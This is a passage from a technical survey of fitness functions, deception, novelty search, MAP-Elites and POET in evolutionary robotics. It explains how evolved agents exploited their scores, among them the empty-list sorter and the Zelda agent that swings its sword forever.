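| Competitive | Doing well against other evolving robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Completing the task, by any means | Very low |

Floreano and Mondada used a behavioural function in 1996 to evolve a small wheeled robot, the Khepera, that drove around a maze without hitting the walls. At each moment it earned

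f = mean(v₁, v₂) × (1 − √|v₁ − v₂|) × (1 − s)

where v₁ and v₂ are the wheel speeds and s is the strongest signal from its proximity sensors. Suppose all three run from 0 to 1. A robot driving straight at full speed in open space earns 1. If one wheel slows to 0.75, the robot earns 0.875 × 0.5 × 1, or about 0.44. If it drives straight but near a wall, with s at 0.8, it earns 0.2. The robots drove almost optimally after 50 generations, but the formula had already described how they should drive. A gentle curve costs more than half the score even where a curve is the best route.

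An aggregate fitness function scores only the result, such as the number of objects a robot has delivered to a nest. This leaves evolution free to find methods the designer didn't think of. In 2000 Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues compared four functions for pushing a box towards a light. They reported that the simplest was the best. It scored the distance the box moved minus half the final distance between the box and the robot. Two of the others scored sensor readings or wheel speeds. Nelson and colleagues caution that the comparison was too small to support a general rule.

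The usual problem with scoring only outcomes is that evolution may never start. If no robot in the first generation delivers an object, all of them score zero and selection can't favor any of them. Roboticists call this the bootstrap problem, and it also kept Avida populations from evolving EQU when only EQU earned a reward. Partial credit helps, but it brings back the designer's assumptions. For instance, rewarding a robot for getting closer to a light can be deceptive in a building where the only route to the light first leads away from it.

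Nakamura kept a score based only on the outcome and made the early tasks easier. A simulated robot had to pick up a peg and drop it outside an arena, and its fitness was the time left when it finished. For the first 100 generations, the robot started with the peg already in its gripper. For the next 400, the peg lay directly in front of it, and for the last 100, the robot started at a random position. The final controllers could do the whole task, but Nakamura had to know a workable sequence of steps to choose the starting positions.

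Scoring outcomes also doesn't prevent exploits. Sims's creatures exploited a score for ground speed, and Krcah's exploited one for jump height. In 2004, Macinnes and Di Paolo evolved walking robots and scored them only on distance travelled. They too added a settling period so that robots would not win by falling. They built the best design from Lego and motors, and it moved about 14 cm a minute, half its speed in simulation.

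### Keeping objectives and tests separate

Designers with several objectives often combine them into a single score, as POET does with distance, tilt and effort. A large gain on one objective can then make up for failure on another. Pareto selection avoids this by keeping the objectives separate. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Selection favours the Pareto front, which is the set of agents that no other agent dominates.

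If Krcah's two scores were separate objectives, the tower and the jumper in the earlier table would both survive, because each beats the other on one score. But the pole beats both of them on both scores, so Pareto selection would favour the pole. Keeping objectives separate protects good agents only when they outscore the exploit on at least one objective.

*Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* lists other benefits, including more varied behaviours and a way around the bootstrap problem, since an extra objective can guide the early generations. The designer still has to choose the objectives, which Nelson and colleagues say takes considerable knowledge of the solution, and then pick a winner from the Pareto front. An agent that beats all others on one flawed objective stays on the front, however badly it does on the rest.

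Lexicase selection applies a similar idea to individual tests. To choose each parent, it puts the tests in a random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on the first test. It then filters the survivors by each later test in turn until one candidate remains. If several remain after the last test, it picks one of them at random.

Suppose a sorting program is scored on 20 tests, of which 19 check that its output is in order and one checks that the output has the right length. A program that returns an empty list passes 19 tests. A half-working sorter passes 12, including the length test. Selection by total score always picks the empty list program. Lexicase selection picks the sorter if the length test comes before all eight of the order tests it fails, which happens one time in nine when the test order is random. The sorter therefore still has offspring, and some of them may fix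 its remaining faults.

*Particularity* (2023) reports that lexicase selection has solved some programming problems that selection on a single total score could not. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) explains that lexicase selection can also favour specialists with worse average performance. A program that comes a close second on every test may never become a parent. For scores that rarely tie exactly, such as distances, researchers use a variant that tolerates small differences.

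Lexicase selection can also take more computation. With 1,000 programs and 100 tests, picking one parent may mean checking 100,000 results. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) notes that running the programs usually takes more computation than selecting among them, so the extra work is often manageable. A more serious limit is that lexicase selection can use only the tests it has. MIT Lincoln Labs had no length test, so the empty-list program would still pass every test.

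## Misleading fitness and the search for novelty, 2008 to 2015

Even a fitness function with no loopholes can be deceptive. For example, if a robot must first move away from a light to reach it, scoring the robot on its closeness to the light discourages the moves it needs. From 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, argued that the more ambitious a goal is, the more likely its fitness function is to be deceptive. They proposed rewarding agents for doing something new instead of for making progress toward the goal.

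### A five-bit trap

The standard small example of misleading fitness is the trap function, which comes from work by Ackley in 1987 and by Deb and Goldberg in 1991. *Multiobjective hBOA, Clustering, and Scalability* (Pelikan, Sastry and Goldberg, 2005) defines it for strings of five bits. A string of five ones has a fitness of 5, and any other string has a fitness of 4 minus its number of ones. The table compares this trap with a flat function that has the same best solution.

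| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap fitness | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Flat fitness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a search starts at 11100, which scores 1 on the trap. Changing a one to a zero raises the score to 2, and changing a zero to a one lowers it to 0. A search that keeps only improvements therefore ends at 00000, where it would have to change all five bits at once to do better. Only strings with four ones are one change away from the best solution, 11111, and their other four possible changes also raise the score. If the search picks among improving changes at random, it reaches 11111 from one in 16 random starts.

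Guessing easily solves a single block, but a string of several blocks is much harder. With 20 blocks, or 100 bits, the same climb would succeed from about one start in 10²⁴. Random mutation could still solve a trapped block by changing all five bits at once, but if each bit changes with probability 1/100, that happens about once in ten billion copies.

Goldberg first defined deception in 1987, for algorithms that cross two parents. These algorithms combine short pieces that do well on average, and a problem is deceptive if combining them doesn't lead to the best solution. In the trap, strings that start with 0 average 2, while strings that start with 1 average only 1.375. Even strings with four fixed ones average 2.5, against 3.5 for strings with four fixed zeros. Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions* later extended the analysis to include how often mutation and crossover break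 such pieces apart.

*Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) calls the flat function a needle in a haystack. It gives search no direction, whereas the trap consistently gives the wrong one. The trap's scores are still informative to an algorithm that doesn't assume higher is better. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020) tested an algorithm that prefers whichever scores have turned up least often. On a trap spanning the whole string, it took almost exactly as long as on the easy problem of maximising the number of ones, because the two problems group the strings in the same way and differ only in the score they give each group. The algorithm gets little information from the flat function, where all strings but one share a score.

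### Novelty search

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) proposed rewarding unusual behaviour instead of fitness.

1. The researcher chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what an agent did. For a robot in a maze, it could be the position where the robot stopped.
2. After each new agent's run, the algorithm finds the k agents with the most similar descriptions, searching both the current population and an archive of earlier agents.
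3. The agent's novelty is its average distance from these k nearest neighbours:

   ρ(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, μ₁) + … + d(x, μₖ)]

4. The agents with the highest novelty reproduce. An agent whose novelty exceeds a set threshold also enters the archive.
5. The algorithm checks whether any agent has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop.

With k = 3, a robot that stops in a crowded corner, with neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away, has a novelty of 2. A robot that reaches an empty corridor, with neighbours 20, 25 and 30 units away, has a novelty of 25 and will reproduce, even if the corridor leads away from the goal. The archive keeps the population from returning to places it has explored and left.

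Searching for novelty differs from trying every possibility because a huge number of different neural networks produce the same behaviour, such as driving into the nearest wall. Once the population has produced those behaviours, a robot has to avoid the wall to do anything new. Similarly, once two-legged walkers have fallen over in every easy way, a new one can be novel only by staying up longer.

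In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compared selection for novelty with selection for fitness, using NEAT for both. NEAT is an evolutionary method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. In the maze tests, fitness was higher the closer the robot finished to the goal, and novelty search used the same final position to describe the robot's behaviour. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, but the hard maze required a longer detour through low-scoring areas.

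| Test | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |
| Two-legged walker, average distance | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | – |

On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. On the medium maze, it always succeeded but needed about 56,000 evaluations on average, compared with 18,000 when selecting for novelty.

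The simulated walker had 15 seconds to travel as far as it could, and its only sensors were contact sensors, one in each foot. Novelty search described each walker's behaviour by its position at every second. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, twice as far as the best from fitness-based search. More than 40 per cent of the fitness-based runs ended with walkers that took fewer than four steps, because lunging forward and falling scores better than an early, clumsy attempt to step rhythmically.

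The maze result is strong evidence that ignoring a goal can help to reach it. The walking result is weaker evidence because even the walkers evolved for novelty averaged only about a quarter of a metre per second. Lehman and Stanley also deliberately left out the usual aids, such as forcing the legs to move symmetrically, and did not compare novelty search with a carefully engineered fitness function.

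### MAP-Elites and the damaged robot

Novelty search does not reward improving a behaviour once it has been found, so a slow walk to a new place counts for as much as a quick one. Quality diversity methods add pressure to improve by keeping the best solution found for each of many kinds of behaviour. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in these steps.

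1. The researcher picks a fitness function and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals gives a grid of cells.
2. The algorithm generates random solutions, measures their fitness and features, and puts each one in its cell. If two fall in the same cell, it keeps the fitter.
3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the solution there.
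4. It measures the copy and finds the cell that matches the copy's features. The copy takes the cell if it is empty or if the copy is fitter than the occupant.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has used up its computing time.

A tall robot therefore competes only with robots of similar height and weight, however fast the short ones are. An improvement in one cell can also spread, because a mutated copy of a robot may fall into another cell and outperform the robot already there.

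The five-bit trap shows how this can overcome deception. If the feature is the number of ones, the grid has six cells, and the cell for four ones keeps its string even though it scores 0. One mutation can then turn that string into 11111. But if the feature is the value of the first bit, there are only two cells, which soon hold 00000 and 10000. Reaching 11111 from 10000 takes four simultaneous mutations, so this feature leaves the search almost as stuck as before.

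Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to help a real six-legged robot recover from damage. Thirty-six numbers controlled its gait. The features were the proportions of time each leg spent on the ground, with five levels per leg, which makes 15,625 cells. In a simulation of the undamaged robot, the algorithm filled about 13,000 cells with the fastest gait it could find for each.

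When the real robot slowed down, it tried the most promising gait on the map and measured its speed. A statistical model then revised the predictions for similar gaits. For example, if a gait that relied on a missing leg failed, the predictions for other gaits that relied on it fell. The robot repeated this until it found a gait faster than 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted anywhere on the map.

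| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait (m/s) | After adapting, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to adapt. The comparison in the table makes the method look better than it should, because the hand-designed gait could not adapt at all. In a fairer test, the same statistical model used the 36 gait numbers directly, without the map, and found no gait that worked. The store of varied gaits was therefore essential. This is some of the best evidence that diversity makes agents more robust, though only the collection as a whole was robust, since any single gait could fail as badly as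 the hand-designed one.

### The argument against objectives

Lehman and Stanley concluded more broadly from novelty search that reaching an ambitious goal takes a series of stepping stones, which often look nothing like the goal. To escape a woven finger trap, for example, a person has to push their fingers together first, which looks like getting more stuck. A fitness function that measures closeness to the goal gives such steps low scores, and selection discards them. A more accurate measure doesn't help, because the steps really are far from the goal. A designer can't reward the right steps directly without already knowing the route.

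*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, a chapter by the same two researchers, adds that the harder the goal, the less its fitness function can guide search. On this view, the most reliable way to achieve something remarkable is to collect interesting stepping stones without deciding where they should lead. Stanley and Lehman later applied the argument to human achievement in the book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*.

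Their main example is Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, presents the site as a way to evolve things whose quality is hard to express as a formula. A small network draws each picture by turning the coordinates of every point into a brightness. A user picks the appealing pictures from a set of 15, and the site uses NEAT to breed the next 15 from them. Users can publish a picture for others to breed further. According to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*, the site had almost 10,000 pictures from over 1,000 users after seven years. The pictures included recognisable cars, butterflies and faces. In 2026 researchers repeated the experiment with an AI model choosing the pictures.

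One well-known picture, a skull, appeared after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them were not trying to breed a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether search could find such pictures when they were set as targets. They took six pictures from the site and ran the same algorithm with a fitness function that measured similarity to the target in both the brightness of each pixel and the changes between neighbouring pixels. They did 20 runs for each target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures.

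| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

A failed run for the skull bred 4.5 million pictures, while the original line of descent had needed about 1,100. Even the successful runs produced clumsier networks than the originals. The original crescent's network used seven functions and seven connections, while the copies averaged 20 and 26, because evolution had matched the target piece by piece. Woolley and Stanley expect such networks to be poor starting points for further evolution, but they did not test this.

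They answer the objection that they chose a bad measure of similarity by arguing that the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a better measure would have penalised those ancestors more heavily. As a check, they ran the simple pattern with the correct network layout supplied, leaving only five connection weights to evolve. With the same measure, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

A more serious problem is that Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from pictures that people had already found. Picbreeder's users had thousands of chances to find something striking, and nobody had asked them for a skull. The figure of 1,100 pictures excludes all the lineages that led elsewhere. They themselves say that a person trying to breed the skull again from scratch would almost certainly fail. They reply that Picbreeder's real achievement is its steady supply of interesting pictures, of which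 the skull is only one.

That reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The experiment shows that similarity to a complicated picture is a poor guide to breeding it, but novelty search was not run on the six targets, so we can't tell whether ignoring the target is a better way to get that picture. Picbreeder's users also applied their own standard, since they could recognise a promising shape and keep it. The hard maze is better evidence for the argument because both methods had to reach the same place.

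### Where novelty fails

Novelty search can fail when there are too many easy ways to be different. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could always reach a new place by wandering into empty space, and the success rate fell from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100. Fitness-based search did no better. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, Cuccu and Gomez (2011) tried a task with many more possible solutions than earlier tests and found that selecting only for novelty had no advantage over selecting for fitness. Using novelty to keep the population varied did improve fitness-based search.

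The number of measurements in the behaviour description seems to matter less than which behaviours agents can easily produce. *BR-NS* (2021) warns that in spaces with many dimensions, an agent's nearest and furthest neighbours become almost equally distant, and notes that most behaviour descriptions have fewer than eight dimensions. Yet Lehman and Stanley consistently solved the walled maze using descriptions of 400 numbers, which recorded a robot's position at 200 moments. This probably worked because the walls and the robot's movement ruled out most combinations of those numbers.

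The description also has to preserve important differences between behaviors. Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into 16 squares and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Search took about three times as long but still worked. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, just 11 of 40 runs succeeded. This description treats a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right path as the same if they are equally far from the goal.

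The designer therefore has to use judgement in choosing the description instead of the score. In the maze, for example, a designer who chooses to record the robot's position has already assumed that position matters. Kistemaker and Whiteson, in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, point out that choosing a description takes prior knowledge of the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) goes further, arguing that exploration, diversity and final reward all depend on the researcher's beliefs.

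Choosing a behaviour description takes work, but usually less than writing a good fitness function, because someone can know that position matters without knowing which way to go. Some experiments suggest that the choice can be fairly crude. Cully and colleagues drew six features at random from a list of 63, and the robot recovered about as well. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) derived descriptions by a standard procedure. Giving more weight to the relevant features focused the search but did not significantly improve the solutions. In both cases, though, researchers had decided which measurements were available.

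The broad argument also depends on the claim that most ambitious objectives are deceptive, which is hard to establish. Forrest and Mitchell, in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?*, found several independent causes of difficulty, of which deception was only one. Lehman and Stanley use a looser definition than Goldberg's. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time, which makes very hard goals deceptive almost by definition. If deception instead means that better scores lead away from the goal, researchers have to check each case, and in many cases following the score works, as it eventually did on the medium maze.

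Lehman and Stanley suggested using novelty search to find rough solutions and then improving those with a fitness function, or rewarding novelty only in agents that meet a minimal criterion. Later work on coevolving mazes and robots developed the idea of the minimal criterion. They did not present novelty search as a general replacement for fitness, and they cite a 2009 experiment by Mouret in which novelty alone solved the maze fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact solutions.

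### When diversity helps

Proofs about quality diversity came late. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) found only one earlier analysis of their running time. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) describes a 2023 result by Bossek and Sudholt for problems in which each added item contributes less as the collection grows. Placing a limited number of sensors is an example, because their ranges overlap. MAP-Elites has one cell for each number of sensors, so it keeps the best set of four even though a set of ten covers more, and it can add a sensor to that set to make a good set of five. It finds a solution at least 63 per cent as good as the best possible in a reasonable expected time.

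The 2024 paper also compares MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that has the same population size and settings. It proves that MAP-Elites does better on a related class of problems and on set cover, where the goal is to cover every item using the sets with the lowest total weight. These proofs show how stepping stones can help, but they cover only problems whose useful features are known beforehand.

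*Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) trained the selection rule itself. One version was trained only to produce high fitness, yet it kept a varied population and beat a standard genetic algorithm on fitness. On a simulated two-legged walker, its novelty score was about 40 per cent of the diversity that MAP-Elites reached, while the standard algorithm stayed below 10 per cent. This suggests that variety is useful even when the only goal is high fitness, although it doesn't prove that the variety caused the higher fitness.

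An archive can grow without becoming more diverse. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, a language model decides whether each new idea differs enough from its nearest neighbours to enter the archive. The archive kept growing throughout the runs, but the average difference in meaning between its entries hardly changed after about the first 100 evaluations. This is probably because the later ideas, though distinct from their neighbours, filled gaps in a region the archive already covered.

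## POET: evolving obstacle courses together with walkers, 2017 to 2020

Novelty search and MAP-Elites vary the agents but leave the task unchanged. Once robots have reached every corner of a maze, they have nothing new left to do in it. Starting in 2017, several researchers who had developed novelty search let the tasks evolve too, so that new mazes or obstacle courses would keep appearing as agents mastered the old ones.

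### Mazes that evolve with their solvers

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that had to solve them. This is coevolution, in which one population's success depends on another that is also changing. Each population had a minimal criterion, a pass mark for reproduction with no extra reward for exceeding it. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one current maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one current network solved it.

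The minimal criterion began as an addition to novelty search, according to *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016). It is closer to nature than a ranking, since an animal only has to live long enough to breed. In Brant and Stanley's experiment, one run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes, along with networks that could solve them. Brant and Stanley needed no archive, and they avoided having to choose a behaviour description, which had caused novelty search so much trouble.

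Wang and colleagues described two weaknesses of this method when they introduced POET. A network that wanders to the exit is as eligible to reproduce as one that takes the shortest route, so there is no selection for better solutions once a maze has been solved. The method also deletes any new maze that no current network can solve immediately, even if one could learn to solve it with a little training. Mazes therefore become harder only by chance, in steps small enough that some existing network can already solve each new maze.

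### How POET works

POET keeps the two populations but trains every agent on its own task. Wang and colleagues at Uber AI Labs, including Lehman, Stanley and Clune, used obstacle courses and the two-legged walkers described earlier. A few numbers define each course: the ranges of stump heights, gap widths and step heights, the number of steps and the roughness of the ground. Each course also has a random seed that fixes where the obstacles fall.

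A run starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats the following steps. Step 6 happens in every iteration, while steps 1 to 5 and 7 happen only at intervals.

1. POET looks for courses whose walker scores at least 200, which usually means that it reaches the end. Only these courses can become parents.
2. It makes up to 512 mutated copies of them. A mutation might widen the gaps by 0.4 or raise the stumps by 0.2. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's walker.
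3. It keeps the new courses on which that walker scores between 50 and 300.
4. It ranks these by novelty, measured as in novelty search but on the courses' own numbers, using the five nearest courses, past or present.
5. Going down the ranking, it tries all the current walkers on each new course, gives the course the best one, and checks the limits of 50 and 300 again. It admits courses until it has filled a quota. If there are then more than 20 courses, the oldest ones leave with their walkers.
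6. Each walker takes one evolution strategies step on its own course.
7. POET tests every walker on all the other courses, both as it is and after one training step there. If a visitor scores higher than the resident walker, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

A course counts as solved when a walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230. The minimum score for accepting a new course is only 50, so POET accepts courses that no walker can yet complete. Suppose a walker scores 240 on one course and 90 on a copy with wider gaps. Minimal criterion coevolution would delete the copy because no walker has solved it, whereas POET keeps it and trains the walker on it.

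The limits of 50 and 300 are meant to keep the fitness function informative. On a course far beyond a walker's ability, every small change to the policy fails in much the same way, and on a very easy one there is little left to improve. POET keeps the same walking score and changes the terrain so that the score still separates better policies from worse ones. The designer still picks the limits, and they make sense only because the walking score rises gradually with progress.

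### The walker that learned to stand

Transfer between courses is the most distinctive part of the method, and the history of one walker in *POET* (Wang, Stanley and Clune, 2019) shows why it can matter. On the first, flat course, the walker learned to shuffle forward in a crouch and scored 298 by iteration 400. The method then created a variant of that course with small stumps and started the crouching walker on it. The walker kept tripping over the stumps and scored 207.

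Over the next several hundred iterations, the copy on the stumps learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET tested this walker on the flat course, where it scored 311 and replaced the crouching one. Further training on flat ground made its gait faster and more energy-efficient, and by iteration 2,300 it scored 349.

The researchers also trained the crouching walker on the flat course for 3,000 iterations with transfer switched off. It never stood up and scored only 309. On flat ground, the walker kept crouching because small changes to the crouch made it slower, but on the stumps, standing helped at once. Training on the harder course led to a better solution of the easier one, whereas an intuitive curriculum (a sequence of training tasks) goes from easy to hard.

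Transfers like this one appear very common in the logs. In each of three runs, POET made roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a resident walker, and about half succeeded. Many of these successes were probably luck, since scores vary from one episode to the next and a visitor needed only to beat the resident's score. When the same team later required a visitor to beat the highest of the resident's last five scores, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 50 to 22 per cent, and POET still solved equally difficult courses.

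### What the walkers could not learn directly

To test whether POET was necessary, Wang and colleagues tried other methods on courses that POET had created and solved. They first used evolution strategies alone, starting from random policies. They made five attempts at each course, with up to 16,000 steps per attempt.

| Course | Best score from direct training |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Very rough ground | 39.6 |
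| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Steep staircase | 24.0 |
| Mixed gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

POET's walkers had scored above 230 on all five. The directly trained walkers typically moved forward to the first serious obstacle and froze. One stretched a foot down into a gap and balanced there until time ran out.

This degenerate behaviour follows from the penalty of 100 points for falling. A walker that stops with 18 points keeps them, while one that tries to jump and falls ends with −82. Even if a single successful jump led to a full score of 230, jumping would raise the average score only if it succeeded more than about 32 per cent of the time. A beginner's jumps succeed much less often, so the score is deceptive. POET's walkers faced the same penalty, but they started with gaps narrow enough to cross.

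The second control, which the researchers call a direct-path curriculum, tested whether making one course gradually harder would give the same benefit. The course began as flat ground. Whenever the walker scored 200, each obstacle setting either stayed the same or moved one step towards the target course. Each attempt could use as much training as POET had used along the target's line of ancestors.

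Wang and colleagues graded the target courses against a standard benchmark for this walker, using three criteria: stumps at least 1.2 times as high, gaps at least twice as wide, and ground at least 4.5 times as rough. A course that met one criterion was "challenging", one that met two was "very challenging", and one that met all three was "extremely challenging". The direct-path curriculum often solved the challenging courses but failed on the two harder grades, and it stopped further from the target as the grade got harder.

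In the third control, the researchers ran POET three more times without transfer. These runs solved no extremely challenging courses, and the courses they did solve covered significantly less of the range of possible obstacles. This control is the most convincing because it compares whole runs instead of testing on courses picked from POET's own results. However, it rests on only three runs of each kind.

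More runs would have required a lot of computing time, because each run of up to 25,200 iterations took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or about 61,000 core-hours.

### Enhanced POET

The first version could generate only the courses that its short list of obstacle settings allowed. Gaps could get wider and stumps higher, but no run could produce an overhanging slope of rubble or a long descent followed by a ditch. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and gives the height of the ground there. Picbreeder used the same kind of network to draw pictures, and NEAT evolves the network in both systems. Early courses are flat or sloping, and later ones can have detail at every scale.

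The old measure of novelty does not work for such terrain, because two networks with very different connections may draw almost the same hill. The researchers instead compared courses by their effect on the walkers, which does not depend on how a computer stores the courses. If a new course changes which walkers do best, it probably poses a new kind of challenge.

They call this measure PATA-EC, for "performance of all transferred agents environment characterisation". To compute it, they test every current and archived walker on a course and clip very low and very high scores, because courses that are far too hard or too easy for a walker give little information about learning. They then replace the scores with ranks from −0.5 to 0.5, as POET's training updates do. The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks.

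In a hypothetical example, walker A is fast, walker B is average, and walker C walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but lets it clear stumps.

| Course | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranks of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 290 | 250 | 210 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Gentle hills | 260 | 230 | 190 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| High stumps | 60 | 120 | 240 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

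The flat and hilly courses have identical ranks, so the distance between them is zero even though they look different. The distance from the flat course to the stumps is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41, so POET would favour the stumps. One limitation is that a course doesn't count as novel if it is harder for every walker by the same amount, or if it adds a new kind of obstacle without changing the order of the existing walkers.

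With PATA-EC, the designer no longer has to decide which features of a course matter, as novelty search and MAP-Elites require. On the original obstacle courses, POET reached the same variety and difficulty with PATA-EC as with the hand-designed measure, but needed about 82 per cent more training. The stricter rule for transfers offset some of this increase by cutting training to about 80 per cent of the original amount.

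### Counting new challenges

The team also proposed a measure of whether a run is still producing new challenges, called the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved" (ANNECS). It counts the courses that meet two conditions. When a course first appears, it must be neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers that the run has produced so far, including archived ones. Some walker must also solve it eventually, which excludes impossible courses. These conditions resemble the later definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues, because the course must be new to the walkers and they must be able to learn it.

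Over five runs of each version, the original POET's count at first rose about as fast as Enhanced POET's, but it levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute this slowdown to harder courses, on which walkers take longer to reach the score that allows a course to reproduce. Each Enhanced POET run kept 40 courses active and took about 12 days on 750 cores, or roughly 216,000 core-hours.

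The comparison changed both the terrain and the algorithm. The original terrain has few kinds of obstacle, and their settings have fixed maximum values, so the richer terrain probably accounts for most of the difference. The researchers give the same explanation. The plateau supports the view of Bedau and colleagues that the rules of a world limit how long evolution in it keeps innovating.

A rising ANNECS count is also weaker evidence of progress than it appears, because it measures how many challenges the population goes on to solve and can keep rising without any individual walker becoming more broadly capable. If each walker can handle only terrain like its own, many new courses will be hard for all of them, and training a new specialist on each one adds to the count. A single walker that could cross everything would stop the count from rising, because no new course would be hard for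 it.

### Targets that POET had already solved

The direct-training and curriculum controls have the same weakness as the Picbreeder experiment, because their targets also came from a list of successes. POET never had to reach a course that somebody else had chosen, so these controls could not show whether it would fail on many courses that a direct-path curriculum would solve.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They argue that an open-ended algorithm has no preset target, so any comparison has to start from what it produced, and they say that POET cannot guarantee reaching a particular goal. For Enhanced POET, they selected courses more systematically. From each of five runs, they took the course with the lowest initial score among the first 10 per cent solved, and did the same for the middle and the last 10 per cent. They also added a second learning method, PPO, a widely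 used form of reinforcement learning, and a new curriculum that raised the target's terrain from flat to full height in steps of 2 per cent.

Each method got five attempts at each of the 15 targets. Direct training solved some of the early courses, but neither evolution strategies nor PPO solved a late one. Since PPO failed too, the problem was not simply that evolution strategies were a poor choice of learner. The curriculum also did significantly worse than POET on late courses. The comparisons still have a selection bias, because every target was a course POET had already solved.

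The training budgets also favour POET. A control could use as much computation as POET had spent on the target's ancestors and on transfers along that line, but the budget excluded computation spent on other branches. With 20 or 40 courses in training at once, one line of descent is a small part of a run. Someone who wanted to solve a single course would have to carry out the whole run, without knowing whether it would ever produce that course. But the same run also solves many other courses, so it would be unfair to count all of its computation against any one of them.

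The controls show that ordinary training from scratch and two reasonable curricula can't produce some walking skills that the same learning method can produce when it trains many walkers on many courses and moves them between courses. They don't show whether a better curriculum designer, or a curriculum that includes detours, could do as well with less computation.

### The same loop in video games

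POET's hand-written walking score suits the task unusually well. It rewards every bit of forward movement, and a walker that maximises it crosses the course. Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020), in *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents*, applied the method to simple video games where this was no longer true. Their system, PINSKY, evolves game levels together with neural networks that play them.

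In their version of Zelda, the player must carry a key to a door while monsters chase the player. The game awards one point each for picking up the key, opening the door and killing a monster, so an agent can score more by killing monsters than by winning. One agent picked up the key, killed a monster and then kept swinging its sword forever.

Dharna and colleagues then changed how agents were scored. In a game of at most 500 moves, an agent that reached the goal in n moves got 1 − n/500, one that died after n moves got n/500 − 1, and one that did neither got 0. For example, reaching the goal in 50 moves earned 0.9, and dying after 50 moves earned −0.9.

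| Version of the game | Solved with the original score | Solved with the new score |
|---|---|---|
| One door | 64% | 90% and 83% (two runs) |
| Several doors | 12.7% | 29% |

The percentages are out of the playable levels that each run generated. With only one or two runs per condition, their exact size means little, but the direction is plausible and important. Evolving the tasks did not make up for a misspecified fitness function, and a better-written function helped a great deal. Wang and colleagues suggest that a future POET could evolve the reward along with the course, but they did not try it, and it would require a way to decide which rewards are good.

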